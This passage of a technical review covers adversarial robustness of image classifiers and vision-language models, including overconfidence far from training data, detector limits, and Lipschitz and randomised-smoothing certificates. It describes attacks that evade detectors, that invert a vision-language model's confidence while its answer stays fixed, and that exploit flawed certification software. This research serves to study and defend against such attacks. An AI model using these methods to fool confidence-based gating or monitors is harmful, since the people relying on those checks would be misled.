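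1. Because every part of the network is piecewise linear, the input space splits into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. Multiplying x by a growing number α moves it along a straight ray. A straight line can't leave a convex region and come back, so the ray crosses finitely many regions and stays in the last one forever.
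3. In that last region, each score changes at a constant rate as α grows. The class with the highest rate eventually takes the lead, and its lead then grows without limit.

Suppose the scores in the last region are 0.5α + 1 for cat and 0.3α + 4 for dog. The two scores are equal at α = 15. At α = 50 the cat score is higher by 7, which gives 99.9% confidence, and at α = 100 it is higher by 17. The theorem requires only that no two classes have the same rates of change in a region, which is almost always true of a trained network.

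A refusal threshold can't catch these inputs, because the network's confidence eventually passes any threshold below 100% as α grows. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides all scores by a constant, only means that α has to be larger to pass the threshold. Hein and colleagues proved that RBF networks avoid this problem, because their confidence approaches an even split among the classes as inputs move far from the data.

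Pixel values can't exceed 1, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, but the effect still appears in practice. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. After they clipped the results to valid pixel values, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

They then trained networks to be unsure about noise. In one version, half of each training batch was smoothed random noise, on which the network learned to spread its confidence evenly across the classes. In the other, an attack first changed each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel to raise the network's confidence. The table gives the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks.

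| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Training on attacked noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Attacked noise | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Attacked CIFAR-10, up to 0.1 per pixel | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

Training on attacked noise fixed the problem it targeted without reducing accuracy, but it made no difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like the training images. It also lowered the confidence on attacked CIFAR-10 images without making them easy to detect. A random clean test image received higher confidence than a random attacked one only 51% of the time, about the same as chance.

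Later methods fix the failure described by the theorem by changing the network. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, added an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its score is a positively weighted sum of the squares of the last hidden layer's activations, while the ordinary scores use the activations themselves. An activation of 100 adds 100 to the score of an ordinary class with a weight of 1, but 2,000 to the score of the extra class with a weight of 0.2. They proved that for ReLU networks the extra class has the highest score far enough along almost every ray. They also point out that networks with layer normalisation, which keeps each layer's activity at a fixed scale, never had the problem, because their scores can't grow without limit.

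These guarantees apply to inputs far from the data. An adversarial perturbation leaves an image very close to the data, where the squared activations need not dominate. A network with the repair can therefore still be confidently wrong about a slightly altered photograph.

### Overconfidence and vulnerability

In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) claimed that an overconfident model is more likely to be vulnerable. They recommended small networks, strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and low-precision arithmetic.

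Their evidence for the general claim is weak. A small CIFAR-10 network with strong weight decay kept about 40% accuracy at 8/255, but it was also adversarially trained, so weight decay may have contributed little. On ImageNet, a full-precision ResNet-18 had an error rate of 97.9% under a one-step attack with a budget of 2/255. Using one-bit weights and activations reduced this only to 96.8%, and it raised the error rate on clean images from 38.8% to 59.6%. The earlier example of multiplying all the scores by ten is also a counterexample, because it doesn't move the decision boundary.

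Salvatore and colleagues found that robust networks tend to be less confident, but adversarial training could produce both robustness and lower confidence without one causing the other. Low confidence on ordinary images also doesn't guarantee low confidence on other inputs. Galloway and colleagues used gradient ascent, starting from noise, to make unrecognisable images that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks labelled with 100% confidence.

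Near the data, adversarial training does make confidence more useful, and *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* gives a proof. If a network assigns a probability of at least p to a wrong label, the true label gets at most 1 − p, so the loss is at least −ln(1 − p). Let ρ be the average of the worst loss within the budget. By Markov's inequality, the share of images with such a confident error nearby is at most

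ρ / (−ln(1 − p)).

If the worst-case loss near each image averages 0.5, at most 22% of images can have a nearby error with at least 90% confidence, and at most 11% can have one with at least 99% confidence. The bound for errors of any confidence is much weaker, at 72%. Moderately successful adversarial training therefore limits confident errors better than errors in general.

The same study tested this on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, using 1,000 images that the network labelled correctly. For every wrong label, a PGD attack with ten restarts searched for the most confident error. The table shows the share of images for which the attack found an error that the network accepted and, in brackets, the share of unaltered images that the network accepted.

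| Network and budget | No refusal | Refuse below 90% | Refuse below 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% (86.7%) | 0.0% (72.6%) |
| Adversarially trained, 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% (90.0%) | 3.8% (75.4%) |
| Adversarially trained, 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% (90.0%) | 16.0% (76.5%) |
| Ordinary, 0.010 | 99.3% | 99.1% (97.2%) | 98.9% (92.6%) |

Refusing to classify low-confidence images is useless for the ordinary network, because the attack can make it almost completely confident in a wrong label. For the adversarially trained network, refusal works well at a third of the training budget and poorly at the full budget of about 0.03. Even at the smaller size, 0.010, a confidence threshold of 90% prevents errors on about 9% of the images but also makes the network refuse 13% of the unaltered ones.

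### What a robust detector would imply

Florian Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) that refusing manipulated images is not much easier than labelling them correctly, if the amount of computation is ignored. His result covers any detector, whether or not it uses confidence.

A classifier that may refuse to answer is robust on an image x at budget ε if it labels x correctly and gives every image within ε of x either the correct label or a refusal. We can use it to build a classifier that never refuses and is robust on x at ε/2. Given a possibly altered image z, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of z for one that the original classifier does not refuse, and returns that image's label.

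Suppose z is within ε/2 of x. The search includes x, which the detector accepts, so it finds at least one accepted image. Every image searched is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so every accepted image gets the correct label. The new classifier therefore classifies z correctly.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it rejects an input whenever some image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. If it accepts an image z within ε of x, the point halfway between them has z's label because z was accepted, and x's correct label because the classifier is robust at ε/2, so the two labels agree.

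The search can't be carried out in practice because it covers a region with thousands of dimensions, but the theorem can be used to check claims about detectors. If a CIFAR-10 detector is robust in this sense on 90% of images at 16/255, as someone might report, then a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 exists. The best network in Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 study has 74%. Tramèr applied this check to 13 published detectors and found that most of the claims made for them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Such a claim could be a breakthrough, but it is more likely that the detector was tested with too weak an attack, given how often adaptive attacks have broken detectors.

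Detection can still be useful despite the theorem. A detector robust at 8/255 implies a classifier robust only at 4/255, and detection could also take less computation. But anyone who proposes a detector should be able to say which of these advantages it uses.

### Checking whether an answer survives small changes

A detector can also measure how much the network's output changes when the image is altered slightly. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested this by applying six mild changes to each image, including a 2-degree rotation, slight blur and JPEG compression. Its consistency score averages two numbers: the share of changes that leave the label the same, and one minus the average change in confidence.

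They compared scores by AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance would give 0.5. On unaltered images, the consistency score did worse than plain confidence in every family of networks they tested. For one group of convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for confidence, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

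The margin, the gap between the top two scores, already predicts which labels will flip. Kalita and Singh proved that a change can flip the label only if the margin is at most √2 times the length of the change in the score vector. If cat leads dog by 3, for example, the scores must move by at least 2.12, as when cat loses 1.5 and dog gains 1.5. The label's consistency can therefore add information only if wrong predictions move further than correct ones with the same scores. When they compared images with similar margins, the size of the movement identified errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

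Consistency is more useful when something has corrupted the confidence. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11, probably because blurring removes some of the noise and changes the predictions that depended on it. A detector trained to combine consistency with confidence kept this advantage only if its training data included labelled examples of similar noise.

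Attacks distort confidence even more. The next table gives the AUROC for telling clean CIFAR-10 images from ones altered by a PGD attack not designed to evade the detector, averaged over 14 networks without special defences.

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Movement of the last hidden layer | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

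At a perturbation size of 8/255, classifiers are almost always more confident on attacked images than on clean ones. A detector could flag images with extreme confidence, but an attacker could respond by stopping the attack earlier.

Kalita and Singh also ran an adaptive attack that rewards a wrong answer for staying the same under the six changes. At 8/255, a moderate reward reduced the detector's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.67, and the attack still changed 86% of the answers. A strong reward reduced the AUROC to 0.05, but only 9% of those attacks changed the answer, so that AUROC mostly reflects failed attacks. The detector makes the attacker's job harder, but how much harder is uncertain because they tried only one kind of adaptive attack.

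### Changing the confidence and keeping the answer

An attacker can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer. Galil and El-Yaniv did this to image classifiers in 2021, lowering the confidence of correct predictions and raising that of wrong ones. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in text. Such attacks matter because some systems accept a model's answer only if its confidence is high enough.

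The attack uses the model's gradients to change pixels by up to 8/255. Khanmohammadi and colleagues kept only the altered images for which the model's full answer matched the original character for character. They tested four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three sets of questions. Each combination used 1,000 items, half of which the model had answered correctly. They measured confidence in seven ways, including the probability of the answer's words and several probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is right.

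Before the attack, the median AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and question set. After the attack, it was at most 0.09, so wrong answers nearly always had higher confidence than correct ones. The AUROC fell below 0.5 in 83 of the 84 combinations of model, question set and measure.

This attacker knows which answers are correct, so these figures are the worst case. A more realistic attacker guesses by treating answers with high initial confidence as correct. Khanmohammadi and colleagues could test this attack fairly on only two measures, and the AUROC for those still fell to between 0.26 and 0.46.

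They also simulated a system whose threshold let through 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. In the worst case, the attack made the system accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. In one test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%.

Training against the attack made confidence less informative on clean images. On one combination, a lightly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack. Stronger training raised the AUROC under attack to at most 0.385 and lowered the AUROC on clean images to 0.629. Before the experiment, the researchers had decided that a successful probe must exceed 0.55 under attack and remain informative on clean images. The best probe in any combination reached 0.536 under attack.

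A probe can't change the internal activity it reads, so it can become robust only by ignoring the directions the attack exploits. Those directions also contain the information about whether an answer is right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues didn't retrain the underlying models, so their result leaves open whether a model trained from the start for this purpose could do better.

Having a second model judge the answer helped only while the attacker had no access to that model. The second model's average AUROC was 0.655 on clean images and 0.571 on images made to attack the first model. It fell to 0.480 when the attacker could query its scores, and to 0.287 when the attacker could use its gradients.

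### Whether discriminative training is the cause

Generative models now work well on photographs, so researchers can test Nguyen and colleagues' suspicion that discriminative training causes misplaced confidence.

A diffusion model can act as a generative classifier. It adds random noise to the image and, for each possible label, predicts the noise assuming that label is correct. It then chooses the label with the smallest prediction error, averaged over many draws of noise. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compared such classifiers with discriminative networks, all trained from scratch, on test data that differed from the training data.

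On tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data, the generative classifier was 90.8% accurate, compared with 78.3% for the best discriminative method. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which a misleading cue usually predicts the kind of bird, its accuracy on the hardest group of images was 79.4%, compared with 32.9%. The advantage was much smaller for recognising blond hair in a dataset with very few blond men, where the figures were 69.4% and 68.9%.

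Li and colleagues explain the difference much as Jacobsen and colleagues explained excessive invariance. Once a shortcut predicts most labels, discriminative training does little to make a network learn anything else, whereas a generative model has to account for the whole image. The comparison is good evidence that discriminative training encourages shortcuts, but it involves no attacks. Li and colleagues note that adversarial robustness has not carried over to this kind of change in the data, so there is no reason to assume that robustness to such changes carries over to attacks.

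The evidence on small perturbations is less favourable. Li and colleagues cite several papers that found generative classifiers to be more robust to attack, but diffusion classifiers use random noise to classify images, which makes them hard to test properly. The results in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* illustrate the difficulty. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) trained small discriminative classifiers on the internal features of a diffusion model, without adversarial training. Their best CIFAR-10 classifier had 73% accuracy on clean images and 56% under AutoAttack. The same classifier scored 44% against a version of PGD that is one of AutoAttack's four components, and 37% against an older iterative attack. Accuracy under AutoAttack should never be higher than accuracy under one of its components on the same images, so the 56% figure is too high. The older attack shows that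 robust accuracy is at most about 37%. Another of their classifiers scored 49% against PGD and 5% under AutoAttack.

These scores are far below the 74% achieved by the best adversarially trained discriminative network. Yagoda and colleagues rank their classifiers below such networks and recommend them mainly because they need little compute to train. The low scores fit Huang and colleagues' finding that diffusion features resist only small perturbations without adversarial training.

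These tests show that features learned by modelling whole images can still be fragile. They don't show how robust a fully generative classifier could be, because they used diffusion features with a discriminative classifier on top. The best-tested robust networks are discriminative, which suggests that the choice of training examples matters more for small perturbations than whether the model is generative. A generative design also doesn't prevent the opposite error, since the generative classifier Binary-ABS did worse on redrawn digits than an undefended discriminative network.

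## From 2019: certificates of robustness and what they guarantee

Even if one attack on an image fails, a better one might succeed. A certificate rules this out by proving that no perturbation smaller than a certified radius changes the classifier's label. Certified accuracy, a lower bound on robust accuracy, is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the perturbation budget.

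Finding the exact distance to the decision boundary is practical only for small networks. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) cites methods that needed up to five minutes per image on a small adversarially trained network and still left at least a fifth of the images undecided. Two faster approaches give a radius that may be smaller than the true distance. One limits how fast the network's scores can change, and the other takes a vote over noisy copies of the image.

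### Dividing the score gap by the Lipschitz constant

Suppose a network scores "cat" higher than the runner-up class by m, and a perturbation can change this gap by at most L per unit of l2 distance. Closing the gap takes a perturbation of length at least m/L, so the label stays the same everywhere within m/L of the image. The network's ordinary output gives m, and L is a fixed property of the network, so the certificate takes no more computation than classifying the image once.

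*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of networks built for this purpose. There, L limits the movement of the whole list of scores, and the radius is m/(√2·L). The same √2 appears in Kalita and Singh's bound on how far the scores must move before the label can flip. For the earlier scores of 5, 2 and 1 and an L of 1, the radius is about 2.12.

Multiplying all the scores by ten raises the gap to 30 and L to 10, so the radius is still 2.12. A large gap alone is therefore not evidence of robustness. In an example by Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 labelled a CIFAR-10 image with a gap of 10.2, but a perturbation of length 0.07 closed that gap. A network with an L of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.34.

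### Loose bounds and lost expressive power

The usual way to bound L is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers. The product can be far too high, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer stretches horizontal distances by 10 and shrinks vertical ones to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every distance unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 100.

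*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports Lipschitz bounds from about 52,500 to 195,600 for versions of ResNet18 on ImageNet. Even with the lowest bound, a score gap of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.00013, far less than one brightness step in a single pixel value.

Layers that preserve the length of every vector avoid the problem, because the product of their constants is exactly 1. A layer preserves length if its weight matrix is orthogonal, meaning that the matrix only rotates or reflects the input. But the network's nonlinear units can still leave some of the allowed sensitivity unused, as the absolute value of x shows.

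A ReLU network can compute |x| by making the pair x and −x, replacing the negative one with zero, and adding the results. Making the pair stretches distances by √2, and adding can stretch them by another √2, so the product of the two layers' Lipschitz constants is 2, although |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If we scale each layer down to a constant of 1, the network computes only half of |x|. Cem Anil and colleagues proved in 2019 that ReLU networks with constrained layers can't represent |x| without this kind of loss.

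Their solution was a unit that sorts its inputs. Given the pair x/√2 and −x/√2, the unit puts the larger value first. Subtracting the second value from the first and dividing by √2 gives exactly |x|, and no layer has a constant above 1. Anil and colleagues proved that constrained networks with sorting units can approximate any function with the same Lipschitz constant, although they measured the layers in the l-infinity norm. A 2025 proof shows the same for ReLU networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Brau and colleagues point out that these results cover only networks with a single output, and that nobody knows whether they extend to a full list of class scores.

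In practice, networks with small constants still tend to be less accurate. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) lists four CIFAR-10 networks with identical layers. The one with a constant of 0.99 is 62% accurate. The other three have constants between 325 and 632 and are 60.5%, 70.5% and 80.5% accurate. The networks may also have been trained differently, so the constraint may not explain the whole gap between 62% and 80.5%.

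Small size has also limited these networks. Most had no more than 32 million parameters, because keeping the weight matrices orthogonal during training took a lot of computation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduced that computation by moving each matrix directly along the set of orthogonal matrices. The steps are small enough for a few terms of a series to approximate the exact update, and a correction once per pass through the data removes the accumulated error.

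They also replaced convolutions with operations that shift part of the image's features by one position. They proved that, when the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves every distance only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Their largest networks have one to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1 is up to 8 points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks.

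Transformers, the design behind most large models, are harder to constrain because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Taking a vote under noise

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a new one with a certificate of robustness. It does not require the Lipschitz constant of the network.

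1. Make many copies of the image, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Let the base classifier label each copy.
3. Return the label with the most votes.
4. Use the vote counts to estimate p_A, the winner's share of the votes over all possible noise, and p_B, the runner-up's share. Convert these into a radius.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the best possible radius from these two shares. Suppose cat wins with a share p_A and an attacker moves the image by a distance r. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves the same distance. We know only the base classifier's vote shares, so we need to find the smallest share that cat could have after the move.

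The worst case is a base classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, with cat on the side that the cloud is leaving. Along the direction of the move, the noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation σ. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For cat to have a share p_A, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of the original image. After the move it is r closer, so cat's share is

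Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

By the same argument, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Cat is certain to win as long as its lowest possible share exceeds the runner-up's highest. The two are equal at

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

which is the certified radius in the l2 norm.

If all the other votes go to the runner-up, p_B is 1 − p_A and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5, a p_A of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64, and a p_A of 0.99 gives 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

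These shares differ from softmax confidence. If the base network classifies every noisy copy as "cat" with only 51% confidence, cat's vote share is 100%. If the network assigns 99.9% confidence to "cat" on the clean image but classifies most noisy copies as "dog", the smoothed classifier returns "dog".

Smoothing is also a Lipschitz method. Brau and colleagues show that Φ⁻¹ of a vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the base classifier. The gap between two labels on this scale therefore changes by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, and dividing the gap by 2/σ gives the radius found by Cohen and colleagues.

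The certificate applies only to the vote, and the base classifier may be just as vulnerable to attack after smoothing as before. Sutton and colleagues showed that a classifier can be accurate under heavy noise and still be extremely vulnerable. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. With σ at 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image typically has a length of about 28, while the certified radius is about 1.

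### What limits the certified radius

Raising σ increases the radius for a given vote share, but it also makes the noisy copies harder to recognise. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, using the best of their noise levels for each radius. Clean accuracy is the smoothed classifier's accuracy without an attack.

| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | l2 radius | Certified accuracy |
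|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

An l2 radius of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel value by its full range, or 1,000 values by about eight brightness steps each.

The number of noisy copies also limits the certified radius. Even if all n copies vote for cat, the true share p could be slightly below 100%. A unanimous vote has probability pⁿ, so a tester who accepts a 0.1% risk of error can claim only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). For 1,000 copies this is 99.3%, which caps the radius at about 1.23 when σ is 0.5. Using 100,000 copies raises the cap only to about 1.91.

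In the l-infinity norm, the certified radius shrinks as the number of pixel values d grows. A change of ε to every value has an l2 length of ε√d, so an l2 radius of R covers l-infinity changes of up to R/√d. An R of 0.64 therefore covers changes of up to 2.9 brightness steps on a CIFAR-10 image, but only 0.4 on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

Cohen and colleagues proved that R is the largest radius that can be certified with Gaussian noise from the vote shares alone. For any longer perturbation, there is a base classifier with the same vote shares for which the perturbation changes the label. They suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms, but in 2020 Avrim Blum and colleagues proved that any noise that certifies a fixed l-infinity radius for every base classifier must have a standard deviation that grows in proportion to √d for nearly all pixels. Because pixel values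 have a fixed range, the noise eventually hides the image as d grows.

Higher resolution offsets part of this loss. If an image doubles in width and height without gaining detail, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so the image can tolerate twice the σ. *SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021) reports a proof that trying to offset the loss by varying the noise from one image to the next also becomes less effective in high dimensions.

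### Certified accuracy in 2026

Smoothing works with any base classifier, but it is useful only if that classifier can label noisy images correctly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares earlier methods on CIFAR-10 for an l1 radius of 0.5. Networks trained without noise had certified accuracies of 10% to 13%, about the same as guessing. Training on noisy images raised them to between 56% and 70%.

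A denoiser can do the same job by removing the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes diffusion models as highly effective denoisers. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used one in 2022 to reach a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at an l2 radius of 0.5, up from 49% in 2019.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives a more recent comparison. At an l2 radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, smoothing without a diffusion model had a certified accuracy of 56%, and a Lipschitz network from 2023 had 35%. The figures in the table come from different base networks, so they show what each approach has achieved, not which is better in principle.

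| Dataset | Certificate | Norm and radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Smoothing, 2019 | l2, 0.5 | 49% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser, 2022 | l2, 0.5 | 71% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, in the 2026 comparison | l2, 0.14 | 56% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz network, 2023 | l2, 0.14 | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing with uniform noise, 2020 | l1, 0.5 | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing with uniform noise, 2020 | l1, 1.0 | 59% |
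| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing with uniform noise, 2020 | l1, 3.0 | 29% |

The smoothing figures for ImageNet are often less precise than they look. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers usually test smoothing on 1% of the validation images to save time. That is 500 images, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

If an attack and a certificate use the same network, norm and budget, the network's true robust accuracy lies between the two scores. The best-known attack score, Bartoldson and colleagues' 74% on CIFAR-10, can't be compared this way with the certificates in the table, because it is for l-infinity changes of up to 8/255 and the certificates use l1 or l2.

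An l2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover the same budget. With σ at 0.5, this requires a vote share of at least 99.97%, even though the noise is longer than the typical distance between two random points in the cube. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the required radius is about 12, far beyond any in the table.

More training data helps certified networks, as it does adversarially trained ones. Brau and colleagues report that adding generated images has raised certified accuracy by as much as 8 points. They also cite Prach and Lampert, who found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5%. At that rate, large further gains would need an enormous number of images.

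### Cheaper certificates

Smoothing is slow because the base network has to label every noisy copy. In the ImageNet comparison above, smoothing used 50 copies to choose the label and another 1,950 to certify it. The Lipschitz network did both in one run.

Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the 1,950 runs with a test that uses a single noisy copy. The test can be as simple as accepting the label if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on a sample of clean, unlabelled images so that smoothing theory extends the guarantee to perturbed ones. For any perturbation within the radius, the expected share of inputs that the test accepts despite a flipped label stays below a chosen limit.

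With a limit of 5%, the test accepted 56% of inputs, compared with 70% for full smoothing, and the measured error was 2.3%. It took 51 runs per image, including the 50 copies for the label, instead of 2,000. Using full smoothing as a fallback for rejected inputs raised the accepted share to 72%, but it also raised the average number of runs per image to 829.

This guarantee is weaker than an ordinary certificate because it holds on average over inputs. Any one accepted image may be vulnerable, and so may most images of a rare class. The 5% limit is also a share of all inputs, so if the test accepts 56% of them, errors could make up about 9% of the accepted ones. An attacker who can choose which images to alter may cause a higher error rate, because the guarantee assumes that the clean images resemble the sample used to set the threshold. The method therefore suits routine screening better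 than defence against someone who studies the system first.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reduces the computation differently, by approximating the network near the image with a linear function and calculating the effect of the noise from that function. This makes certification almost ten times faster.

In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) start from a pretrained encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of features. They assume the features of each class roughly follow a normal distribution, and assign each image to the class whose distribution best fits its features. The gap between the two best fits gives a radius in feature space.

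Their method turns the localisation theory of Pal, Sulam and Vidal into a working classifier, and they report certified accuracy at or near the best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But converting a radius for features into one for images requires a bound on how much the encoder stretches distances (its Lipschitz constant), which is again difficult to obtain.

### Certified labels that are wrong

A certificate proves that the predicted label stays the same under perturbations up to a given size, whether or not that label is correct. In the ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, smoothing certified 70.1% of the images, but only 56.1% were both certified and correctly labelled. About a fifth of the certificates therefore applied to incorrect labels. Certified accuracy excludes these images, but there is no way to identify them when the system is in use.

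A large certified radius does not reliably indicate a correct label either. Jeong and colleagues attacked a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with σ at 0.5. The correct label had an average vote share of 66.4% on clean test images, while the leading wrong label had an average share of 82.0% on images that the attack had moved by up to 5 in the l2 norm. With two labels, these shares correspond to radii of 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong labels would typically have larger certified radii.

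Some of those perturbations change what the picture shows, and others only remove detail. Jeong and colleagues trained the network to be less confident about such images, which slightly raised the average certified radius, from 0.720 for an earlier method to 0.737. The certified MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues tested with redrawn digits had the opposite problem, in which the original label was right but no longer fits the altered image.

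Certificates can still help a system that receives images from an attacker. Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε, and the system accepts the altered image only if its certified radius is at least ε. The original image is then inside that radius, so the classifier must give it the same label. Mangal and colleagues use this argument to prove that no accepted image is adversarial in the prediction-change sense. However, the attacker can force the system to reject an image by moving it to a point where its certified radius is less than ε.

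The guarantee also depends on the software that computes it. A common method of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the estimate too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a study that exploited flaws in a published certification program. The program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an l2 radius of 1.58 for a network that had adversarial examples within that distance.

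### Certifying confidence

A classifier's confidence can change even when its label doesn't. A perturbation could lower the probability of "cat" from 94% to 40% and raise "dog" and "truck" to 30% each, and a certificate for the label would still hold. A system that uses confidence to decide when to involve a person needs a separate guarantee for the confidence score.

For a network with a known Lipschitz constant L, we can use the softmax function to bound how much a perturbation changes the confidence. If the scores move by a distance s, no probability can change by more than (√2/4)·s, or about 0.35s. When L is 1, a perturbation of length 0.1 moves the scores by at most 0.1, so it can change the confidence by at most about 3.5 percentage points. Unlike the certified radius, this bound depends on the scale of the scores, so multiplying them by ten also multiplies the bound by ten.

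Smoothing gives a similar bound for vote shares. With σ at 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.25 can move a share of 90% to anywhere between 78% and 96%. The bound does not apply to the base network's softmax confidence.

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, studied calibration, which is the match between confidence and accuracy. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the images for which its confidence is 80%. They sort images into bins by confidence and bound the mismatch in each bin after any perturbation of length up to R. The bound is the sum of

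- the mismatch measured on clean images;
- an allowance for the limited number of images;
- R times the fastest rate at which confidence changes in that bin.

Suppose the measured mismatch is 3 points, the bin has 1,000 images, and confidence changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. For an R of 0.1, the bound is the sum of 3 points for the measured mismatch, 4.3 for the limited sample, and 5 for the perturbation, or about 12 points.

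The method works with existing networks, but it doesn't give a strict proof, because it takes the rate of change from the gradient at each clean image and the confidence may change faster nearby. Fillioux and colleagues tested it on 11 medical image datasets with an R of 0.1. For two of the vision transformers they tested, the bounds held in 90% to 99% of bins when the test images resembled those used for calibration. On three datasets where the test images did not resemble the calibration images, the bounds for a ResNet18 held in only 23% to 57% of bins.

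The bounds were also loose, differing from the actual mismatch by an average of 32 to 50 points for the same two transformers. A hospital could learn little from a guarantee that wide, although two simple alternatives failed far more often, holding in fewer than half of the bins.

### Whether l_p certificates are worth having

Nearly all these certificates use an l_p norm, the family that includes l1, l2 and l-infinity. Mangal and colleagues defend them against critics who say the norm limit is too weak, because a real attacker can rotate an object or put a sticker on it and change the image by far more than the limit allows, and also too strong, because few attackers can control every pixel. They also admit that companies use vulnerable models anyway and that few have adopted certified ones.

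Their main reply is that a classifier must at least resist tiny changes. If it fails on an invisible perturbation, it is using patterns that mean nothing to people, whatever else an attacker might try. Some of the methods can also certify robustness to other changes, such as rotations, by limiting the angle instead of the pixel values.

They also argue that nobody can write down a formal rule for when two pictures mean the same thing. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker could fool both networks at once, which would make the proof unsound. Borji's proposal to test every change that preserves the true label is closer to what people want from a classifier than a norm, which matches human judgement poorly. But of the two, only a norm can currently support a proof.

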